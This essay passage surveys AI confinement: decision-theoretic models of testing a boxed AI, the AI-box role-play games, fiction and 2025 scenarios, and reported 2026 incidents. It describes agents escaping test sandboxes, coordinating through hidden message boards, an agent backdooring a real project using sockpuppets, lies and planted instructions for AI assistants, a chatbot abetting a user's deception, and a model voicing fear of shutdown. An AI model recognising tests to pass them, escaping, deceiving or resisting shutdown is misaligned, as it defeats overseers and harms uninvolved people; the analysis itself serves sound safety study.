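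Whether a character has faith by Buchak's definition doesn't depend on whether they are a machine or a human. Cutie probably doesn't, because it believes it has proved that the Master exists and so doesn't think it is taking a risk. Sharon does, because she prefers to carry on with her mission when a witness offers her evidence that the humans have lied about her child.

Her case also shows what is worrying about faith, because the evidence was true and it mattered to her more than anything. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the general argument in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Whatever you would have done without looking at the evidence, you can still do after looking. So if looking is free, it can't make you worse off on average, and it makes you better off if there is some result that would change your mind for good reason. In symbols, with U(*a*) for the value of an act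 *a* and *e* for the evidence,

E[max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | *e*)] ≥ max over *a* of E[U(*a*)].

The left side is what you can expect if you look first and then pick the best act given the result. The right side is what you can expect from the best act chosen without looking. Good assumes that you know how reliable the evidence is, that you will respond to it sensibly, and that looking doesn't itself change the situation.

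Buchak accepts the proof for people who maximise expected value. Such people can rationally stop looking only when the evidence isn't free, for instance because waiting for it would mean losing the chance to act. But she thinks rational people may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes, and for them looking can be the worse choice even when the evidence is free.

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that her friend is honest. If she lends him money, she gains 10 if he is honest and loses 10 if he isn't, so lending has an expected value of 8. She could first ask an acquaintance, who speaks badly of one honest borrower in ten and half the dishonest ones. A bad report would lower her confidence to 64 per cent, but if she maximises expected value she would still lend, so asking would neither help nor hurt her.

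Suppose instead that she is cautious. In Buchak's theory, she starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely she is to do at least that well. If the weight is the square of the probability, lending without asking is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20, which is 6.2. A bad report would now stop her from lending, although it would still probably be wrong about him. If she asks first, she loses 10 in 5 per cent of cases, gains nothing in 14 per cent and gains 10 in 81 per cent. To her that is worth −10 + 0.95² × 10 + 0.81² × 10, or about 5.6, so she does better by not asking.

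A defender of Good can reply that her real problem is her own later reaction, and that a theory that makes people avoid free information is flawed. Even if Buchak is right, her argument applies only when the person is already confident enough to act and the evidence on offer is weak enough that a bad result could easily mislead. Sharon's case arguably met both conditions, but a gatekeeper with a dangerous prisoner usually isn't confident enough to act.

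### A free test for a prisoner

In the release rule's example, the gatekeeper gains 10 by releasing an honest AI and loses 1,000 by releasing a dishonest one. If he is 95 per cent confident that the AI is honest, releasing it is worth −40.5 on average, so he does better to refuse, which is worth 0.

Now give him a free test that honest machines always pass and dishonest ones pass 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such machines, 950 are honest and 50 are not. All the honest ones pass, and so do 5 of the others. A machine that passes is therefore honest with a probability of 950 in 955, or about 99.5 per cent, which is just above the 99 per cent or so that he needs. If he releases the AI only after a pass, he can expect

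0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 4.5.

The test has made a losing offer worth taking, as Good's result allows. Faith would not have helped the gatekeeper, because committing himself before the test means accepting −40.5. A gatekeeper with Buchak's caution would still say no, because with the squared weights, release without a test is worth about −88 and release only after a pass is worth about −1.

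All this assumes that a dishonest machine takes the test as it comes. If it can tell that it is being tested, it will do whatever an honest machine would do, and pass. Suppose that a dishonest machine has a probability *q* of recognising the test and passes 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Releasing after a pass is then worth

4.5 − 45*q*.

The value reaches zero when *q* is 0.1. If a dishonest machine can spot the test more than one time in ten, the gatekeeper should go back to refusing.

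More tests help only to a limited extent. If he adds a second test that is independent of the first, a dishonest machine that recognises neither will pass both only 1 per cent of the time, and he can tolerate a *q* of about 0.18. But a machine that recognises one of his tests may well recognise them all, and then it will pass however many he sets. Even with unlimited tests, he can't tolerate a *q* above 0.19. He would do better to make the test look like an ordinary day, or to watch how the machine behaves when it has small freedoms that it really could abuse.

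When *q* is 1, every machine passes and the result carries no information. A gatekeeper who knows this ignores the result and refuses to release the AI, so running the test does him no harm. One who still believes that dishonest machines fail nine times out of ten will release the AI, though he would have kept it boxed without the test. He expects to gain 4.5, but the true expected value is −40.5.

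## From story to experiment among AI researchers

A gatekeeper who knows his tests are worthless can still refuse to release the AI, because refusing takes no skill. The AI researchers who took up this plot argued that a clever enough AI would persuade him to release it anyway, and one of them tried to prove this by playing the AI himself.

### Vinge's fast prisoner

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted machines more intelligent than people and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted I. J. Good, the mathematician who made the argument about free evidence. Good had written in the 1960s that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them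 how to control it. Under that condition, people would have to rely on the machine itself for instructions on restraining it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine these machines physically or bind them with rules, then examine their output and use it safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of their own time, he said, the captives would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

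At that speed, a master who takes two minutes to read a page gives the prisoner nearly four years to work on the next one. But Vinge's argument assumes that time to think can make up for missing information. The person in the house already knows what people are like, while an AI that had learned little about its masters might spend those four years on a mistaken theory of them. Vinge himself raised a related doubt when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

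Unlike the jinni and Ava in *Ex Machina*, his prisoner also never asks to leave. Its masters follow advice that looks useful, and it gets out as a side effect. Resolving to refuse every request for release would not make a gatekeeper any safer, because he would never receive one.

Vinge didn't expect rules built into the machine's mind to work either. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build unrestricted machines.

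### Ten dollars for saying no

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with superhuman AI. He kept meeting people who wanted to build an AI in sealed hardware and let it out once it had convinced them it was safe. He told them the AI would convince them whether or not it was safe. They answered that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list about the future of AI, Yudkowsky (2002) announced that he had tested his claim on two people.

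Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. If the gatekeeper refused to let the AI out, Yudkowsky had to pay him. Nathan Russell, who stood to win $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who stood to win $20 that July, both let it out.

The two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second, and says he had kept to the AI's side of it in both. Under the protocol, the AI player can't bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life, though the AI he is playing can promise or threaten anything. To win, he has to get the gatekeeper to decide to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does getting him to accept a dangerous blueprint or a limited internet connection, so Vinge's prisoner, who escapes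 through helpful advice, would lose this game.

The gatekeeper has to keep talking, and until the time is up he can't destroy the AI for arguing its case. Otherwise he may resist however he likes, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced by anything. He also decides any dispute about the rules.

The AI player decides the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI supplies one and it works. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what he sees. Yudkowsky's reason is that an advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. In terms of the free test, this sets *q* at 1, so the gatekeeper should refuse unless he was almost certain beforehand that the AI is honest.

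Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When someone on the list asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky replied that readers would only say the transcripts wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened, he said, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer.

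He has a point, because someone who can resist the argument that worked on Russell might give in to a different one. But because of the secrecy, readers can't judge whether the games resembled real confinement.

People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him.

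### What five games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page. He told a sceptic on the list that the games were meant to refute people who said that nothing could persuade them. One real release is enough to do that, so for this purpose it hardly matters that there were only five games.

Five games are too few to give much of an estimate of how often gatekeepers give in. With three releases in five, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 per cent to 95 per cent, and even that assumes the players were a random sample. The early gatekeepers believed in confinement and couldn't imagine giving in, while the later ones had real money to lose and mostly seemed curious.

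Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers are more likely to hold out when more money is at stake. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. If the stakes made no difference and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30 per cent of the time. The gatekeeper who let him out in the third game has said he went in intending to be indifferent to the money. He still supports confining AIs, so whatever got him to open the box didn't convince him that confinement is useless.

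A 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *about the ai box experiment*, raises the serious objection that the games show only that Yudkowsky can get somebody to post a message saying they let him out. A gatekeeper in a low-stakes game knows that typing the words will cost him $10 and do no other harm. He might type them because he has lost an argument and thinks he should admit it, or because he would like the public to worry more about AI. Neither reason would matter much to a guard who thought the AI might kill him. But a real AI might have a cure for cancer, so the game leaves out much of the temptation as well as the fear.

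The AI in these games was played by Yudkowsky, a human typing at a keyboard, whereas Vinge's fast prisoner would have about 228 years to think during a two-hour conversation. If a person can sometimes win, a much more capable mind would probably win more often, as far as winning depends on skill in argument. But some of Yudkowsky's success may have come from knowing what the other players were like, because he was human and shared their interests, and an AI would have to get that knowledge some other way.

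### Tuxedage's games

In 2013 a LessWrong user called Tuxedage played the AI in a series of games, winning two and losing three. He published reports on the games but not the transcripts. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* describes the first win, against a user called SoundLogic. Readers later asked whether SoundLogic still thought that releasing the AI was right. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic no longer did, and suggested that the game had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase". A real AI would only need to keep the gatekeeper persuaded until he opened the box, so a later change of mind wouldn't help.

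Tuxedage played his next two games against the highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 after a loss, with the winnings going to Yudkowsky's institute. Tuxedage put his chance of winning at 90 per cent against the first, Alexei, and at 85 per cent against the second, who stayed anonymous. Alexei put it at 2 per cent and the anonymous player at less than 1 per cent. Both gatekeepers won, in games of 13,000 and 17,000 words.

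The two winners came away more impressed with the AI player than before, even though they had just beaten him. Alexei now gave Tuxedage an 80 per cent chance of winning against an average person, and the anonymous player gave him 90. Both had felt close to giving in, which is some evidence of his skill. But Tuxedage wondered whether they were exaggerating the experience because they had paid for it, and he wrote that he wasn't sure what his games proved.

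Alexei had asked for a rule change so that he, rather than the AI player, would decide the facts of the imaginary world. He could say, for example, that the AI's makers had ignored safety. He believes he would have lost under the original rules. That is plausible, because under those rules the AI player supplies all the evidence about the AI he is playing.

Alexei also read the transcript of the anonymous game and confirmed that it was genuine, which provides a modest outside check. Tuxedage himself calls wins by the AI "the exception rather than the norm". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes another AI win, as reported by the gatekeeper who lost.

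A commenter on Tuxedage's report couldn't see why anyone ever loses, and thought the game ought to end in an impasse because neither side has any reason to keep a promise. The gatekeeper can accept the cure for cancer and leave the box shut, and the AI can promise not to eat the Earth and then eat it. This is the commitment problem again. The reasoning is correct, but some gatekeepers open the box anyway.

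### Giving the key to someone else

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the person who talks to the AI can also release it. Real prisons don't work like this. In a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, a user called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. They would have to persuade a system, which can check its guards' decisions and punish disloyal ones. Byzantine Laser, who opened the discussion with *The AI Box Experiment*, suggested giving control of the computers to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another user pointed out that therapists talk to prisoners all the time and never have the keys to the cells.

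More guards help only if the AI has to persuade all of them. Suppose three gatekeepers decide independently and each gives in 60 per cent of the time, which was Yudkowsky's success rate. If all three have to agree, the AI gets out 22 per cent of the time. If any one of them can release it, it gets out 94 per cent of the time. If a majority is enough, it gets out 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with a single gatekeeper. Real gatekeepers probably wouldn't decide independently, because they may find the same argument convincing or influence each other. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions as possible future tests but said he didn't have time to run them.

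Arenamontanus saw a limit to the prison model. The AI might get out through a program that somebody runs on an internet-connected computer, or through harmless-looking advice that somebody follows, like Vinge's "helpful advice". That person wouldn't need the power to release the AI, just as a prison therapist can carry out a message without having a key.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring over many conversations. If each has a 1 per cent chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations is 63 per cent. Arenamontanus wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it in a peer-reviewed paper. He suspected that people in AI ethics would rather work on other problems because they were already convinced.

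### Chalmers's leakproof world

If conversation is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to avoid it. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested building AIs inside a simulated world and watching how they behave before deciding whether to let them into ours. Ideally the simulation would be "leakproof", so that nothing inside it could affect anything outside.

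Chalmers saw that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be pointless. People build an AI because they want something from it, even if they only want to see what it does, and whatever they see will affect them. If they also talk to it, an AI more intelligent than they are may persuade them to release it. He therefore wanted to restrict the information that goes into the simulation as well as what comes out. An AI that knows nothing about human beings, or doesn't know they exist, would find it hard to manipulate them. In Egan's "Crystal Nights", the billionaire Daniel Cliff has a simulated world of this sort, but he loses that protection when he introduces himself to the AIs inside it.

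Colin Hales (2002) had come close to the same idea on Yudkowsky's mailing list. He called the AI in the experiment "the genie in a bottle" and thought that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have ended up in the bottle. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected some people to train an AI with access to the outside world and box it afterwards.

Keeping an AI ignorant makes it much less useful, because it can't help people with problems it knows nothing about. A simulated mathematician might still prove theorems, but it couldn't treat a patient or draft a contract. The idea would also be hard to apply to a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing in pretraining.

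### Researchers write their own versions

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team, the Omegas, who build an AI called Prometheus and keep it off the internet. They decide against selling computer games it has designed, in case it hides code in them, and sell animated films instead. The confinement works and protects people from Prometheus, but it doesn't protect them from the Omegas, who become so rich and influential through the AI that they end up running the world.

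Later in the book, Tegmark imagines Prometheus escaping. It wants to help humanity, but its keepers slow it down. He compares Prometheus to the only person over the age of five left alive. The children lock this adult in a cell and ask for help in making humanity flourish. The adult would want to get out for the children's own good, and would find it very frustrating to explain everything through the bars. Vinge's masters were only slow, but these jailers also lack the knowledge to do the work themselves, and the reader is inclined to side with the prisoner.

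In one version of the escape, Prometheus chooses Steve, an Omega whose wife has recently died. It recreates her on his screen and gets him to connect her old laptop, which it uses to break out. Steve is as lonely as Caleb in *Ex Machina*, but Caleb decides to free the AI, while Steve thinks he is getting some of his wife back. Prometheus wouldn't have won under Yudkowsky's rules, because Steve never decides to let it out.

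The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned used this plot in a 2018 paper on messages from space, "Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible". They imagine a message that offers humanity a galactic library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. People run it in a sealed facility on the Moon, with bombs in place to destroy it. The AI offers them a cure for cancer and asks for a little more computing capacity in return. Accepting would seem reasonable to them, but they would then be trading with the AI, and it isn't clear where they would stop. One night the AI tells a guard that his daughter is dying of cancer, and offers him the cure in return for a small favor.

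The first of these trades is almost the one that Salib and Goldstein recommend to keep the peace, but Hippke and Learned think such trading is how the prison fails. Which view is right depends largely on how the AI uses what it receives. The AI on the Moon is asking for the thing that makes it more capable, and it is dealing with a frightened parent in the middle of the night.

Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, but they would still read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. The release rule makes that choice hard to defend. If reading the message could destroy humanity, they would need to be extremely confident in senders they would know almost nothing about.

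Randall Munroe reversed the plot in number 1450 of his web comic *xkcd*, "AI-Box Experiment" (2014). One character explains that a superintelligent AI can convince anyone of anything, so it can't be kept in a box if it can talk. His companion opens the box. The AI says it liked the box and wants to go back in. The man refuses, then gives in and puts it back. The joke follows from Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI that can always get its way would stay in the box only if it wanted to.

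### Two scenarios from 2025

Two scenarios published in 2025 belong to the same tradition, but their AIs have little need to persuade a lone guard. *AI 2027*, published in April by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes a company called OpenBrain that uses its AIs to do AI research. Its staff find evidence that one of these AIs, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and intends to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only months behind.

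In one ending they go on. The successor, Agent-5, is charming and extremely useful, and the committee gives it more freedom step by step. It also warns them about the weapons China is developing, which is M3GAN's argument about a worse enemy on a much larger scale. No one ever faces a single decision about whether to release it. Persuasion still matters a great deal, but Agent-5 is persuading a government that already wants to be told to hurry. Competition is much of the reason it gains its freedom, as Vinge predicted.

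In the other ending, the committee slows down. The staff cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, then question the AI under closer watch and catch it lying. They shut it down and build systems whose reasoning they can read. In the terms of the free test, cutting off the shared memory lowers *q*, because an AI whose copies can't share information will find it harder to pass every test.

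In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky helped found, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable, the AI in their scenario, uses computer networks to copy itself out of the company that made it, so it doesn't have to ask a gatekeeper to let it out. It deals with people mainly after its escape, when it needs money and physical labor, and some of those who work for it don't know what they are working for. Later it secretly spreads a disease that causes cancer. People need AI to find treatments, so they give it more computing power.

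Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something much more intelligent than people would find some way to win, but that nobody can predict which way, so they don't claim that events would follow this course. The book's main argument therefore doesn't depend on Yudkowsky having been right about the gatekeepers of 2002. If he was right, a company that took Sable off the network would still have to worry about the people who talk to it.

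## What real systems and their users have done

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents reached outside their confinement without asking anyone, as the fictional Sable did. People who have tried to free an AI have mostly done so for chatbots that couldn't have left even with help. One agent spent a day and a half trying to win over a man who could refuse it, but it wasn't asking him to let it out.

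### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was the first person to become widely known for taking a language model's side. In 2022, while testing Google's unreleased conversational model LaMDA for biased and hateful output, he came to believe it was a person. That June he published an edited conversation in which LaMDA wrote that it deeply feared being turned off and that this would be like death for it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, told reporters that the evidence was against his claim, and later fired him.

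The requests Lemoine reported from LaMDA were modest. He said it wanted Google's researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and to treat it as an employee rather than as property. He also said it had asked for a lawyer, and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. The Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* makes a similar appeal when it asks for asylum. But Lemoine was LaMDA's advocate rather than its gatekeeper, because it didn't ask to leave Google's computers and he had no power to move it.

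The conversation Lemoine published is weak evidence that LaMDA wanted anything. Early on, he told it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It agreed. A model trained to produce plausible replies would probably agree whether or not it felt anything, so the answer should have done little to persuade him. Caleb likewise couldn't tell from what Ava said whether her affection was real, though she, unlike LaMDA, raised the subject herself.

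### A computer in the basement

James, a married father in New York State who works in technology, went further than Lemoine. Gold describes his case in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, a CNN report from September 2025. James had long used ChatGPT for everyday questions, and in May 2025 he began holding thought experiments with it about the nature of AI. By June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison", and he spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to host it.

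James says it was his own idea that ChatGPT needed freeing. He noticed that it remembered their earlier chats without his feeding them back in, and he didn't know that OpenAI, which runs it, had extended its memory. He took the new feature for a sign of a mind and concluded that he had to get ChatGPT out.

The chat logs James gave CNN show that ChatGPT, which he called Eu, warmly went along with his plan. It helped him choose the equipment and coached him through the installation. When he told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, it praised the cover story and added that "it buys us time". Unlike Caleb and Cameron, who have hardly anyone to talk to, James had a wife, but he had misled her, so she didn't know there was anything to talk him out of.

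James had no way to free ChatGPT, because it runs on OpenAI's computers and pasting commands into a machine in a basement doesn't move it. He ended up with something he calls "very slightly cool". The same devotion would be more worrying in an employee with access to the model itself.

James now thinks that an early conversation about sentience led ChatGPT to start playing a part, and that he didn't notice. This fits what Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told CNN, which is that developers train these systems to give answers that people judge to be good. A chatbot trained this way is quite likely to play a captive mind if the user brings one up. Ava studies her gatekeeper to work out which story will move him, but James supplied the story himself and the chatbot continued it.

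Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives outside Toronto, had a similar experience that May, although he wasn't trying to free anything. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and then that they had found a security flaw that governments urgently needed to know about. He asked several times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept telling him it was. He got a different answer only when he took the claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini. James gave up his own belief halfway through a newspaper article about Brooks. Both men had been checking ChatGPT's claims with ChatGPT, and both changed their minds after turning to another source.

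We can't tell from a few stories how common this is. Brooks helps to run a support group, the Human Line Project, whose members describe hospital stays and divorces that CNN has not confirmed. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, told CNN that he had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis had worsened partly through talking to chatbots. Members of the support group tend to report long, rambling conversations in which the chatbot keeps affirming them, according to Michigan Public (2026). One member, presumably the same James, said he "got dopamine from every prompt" while he thought he was talking to a digital god. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become unreliable in long conversations, and these conversations went on for hours at a time.

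### Keeping GPT-4o

Other users wanted OpenAI to keep a model rather than free it. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5. So many of them protested that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Some protesters described GPT-4o as a friend or a partner.

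Their campaign resembles HAL's plea to stay switched on more than Ava's escape, except that humans did the pleading. They also had influence over the owner, which James lacked. He couldn't release ChatGPT, but when many customers are attached to a model, they can change what a company does with it, at least for a while.

### How well AI persuades strangers

James was already half inclined to believe in Eu. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people who have no such leaning. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, supported the study and employs several of the researchers.

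In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. For each group of human persuaders, the table shows how many points they moved people compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved people than they did.

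| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of debaters.

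Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

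A gatekeeper could use this by making a confined AI send short, slow replies. That wouldn't address Vinge's fear of a confined AI with years to think between its masters' sentences. The researchers limited how much the AI could write and how soon it could answer, but didn't test what it could do with more time to think.

In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

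Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a later change of mind, like SoundLogic's after losing to Tuxedage, doesn't undo an AI's release.

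The participants in these experiments weren't guarding anything and hadn't been asked to hold out, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Someone who moves 13 points, from 30 to 43, still disagrees with the proposal, while a gatekeeper who lets the AI out does something he had resolved not to do. The gatekeeper also knows that his partner is an AI with a reason to persuade him, so he can discount what it says. The donations were closer to a real decision, but a participant could lose at most a pound.

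The results bear on one doubt about Yudkowsky's games, that he might have won because he was a human who understood other humans. Frontier models now persuade people better than some very skilled humans do, at least by text and on policy questions. They seem to do it by giving people more to read, which may not work on a gatekeeper who has decided in advance that no argument will be enough.

### Getting out without asking

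In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed-off environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, they exploited a security flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to find secret information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services.

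Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave more detail at a security conference in August. For weeks the agents had been using a piece of the company's internal software as a message board, where they shared passwords and assigned each other jobs. OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, but the agents set up another board by a different method. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, cutting the link between copies of Agent-4 works.

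Of all the incidents that summer, this one looks most like a prison break, since the agents left a closed box without permission. But they got out through a flaw in the software, without persuading anyone to open the box.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had got outside them three times. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the Anthropic and Meta tests had an internet connection by accident. That sounds more like human error than an escape, though Anadolu writes that the Claude models "escaped". The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also lists Google and the Chinese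 company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

At least one case happened outside a laboratory. An Australian man reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. It hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place to move him up the waiting list.

Digital Health Insights describes the earlier breaches as machines attacking machines and contrasts them with the incident at AISI, where an agent chose to target people.

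### The maintainer who said no

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, concerns a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated company network, for example to find a protected piece of data. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and left internet access open. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test that were directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

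A single Mythos 5 agent was behind most of this. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes its reasoning. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the challenge and found a software project whose name matched a word used in the exercise. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the simulated network. Both matches were coincidences. The agent decided that if it hid harmful code in one developer's program, a machine inside the exercise would eventually install it.

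To do this, it needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the program. The agent offered him a working bug fix with the harmful code hidden behind it, and spent 34 hours trying to get the change accepted. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no connection to the test, looked at the code and publicly warned that it was malicious. The agent denied this, rewrote the record of its changes, and said it had accidentally left in something from private testing.

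The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, where it claimed to use the program and to have reviewed the code without finding anything wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. It also wrote to the developers under false names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read the project's pages. Thubron reports that it signed one message in Danish to convince a Danish-speaking maintainer.

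Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI, and that he began to doubt his conclusions when two people contradicted him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in an isolated system, analysed it with Claude's help, and found he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

Several guards are safer than one only if they judge independently. Demir thought two other people had looked at the code and disagreed with him, but both were the same agent using different names. He recovered because he could check the code without relying on anyone's word, since a program does the same thing when it runs, whatever its author says about it. Caleb had no such check on Ava's feelings, because he could learn about them only from her.

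AISI says it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear this clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". The likely frequency of such behaviour is less clear. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with Sol, but The Hacker News points out that the report doesn't establish that AISI tested the two under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

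The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs it had given the agents wrong instructions that made the challenge seem impossible within its limits, though some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended. The institute had never told them not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was watching the runs live. A general security alert on 28 July revealed the problem, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

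### What the model answered and what it did

AISI couldn't say in August how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent, in its reasoning, judged that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably the real one. Even so, it treated the developers as part of the exercise.

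Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October 2026. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it what was in scope and whether the attack would hurt anyone.

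With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Gatekeepers in fiction mostly rely on interviews, but there is reason to doubt interviews even when the prisoner is honest. In the free test discussed earlier, a dangerous machine could pass only by luck or by recognising the test, whereas Mythos 5 could answer a direct question correctly and then act against that answer on the job, without necessarily having lied. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions about its situation. To find out, they would need details of how Anthropic trained it.

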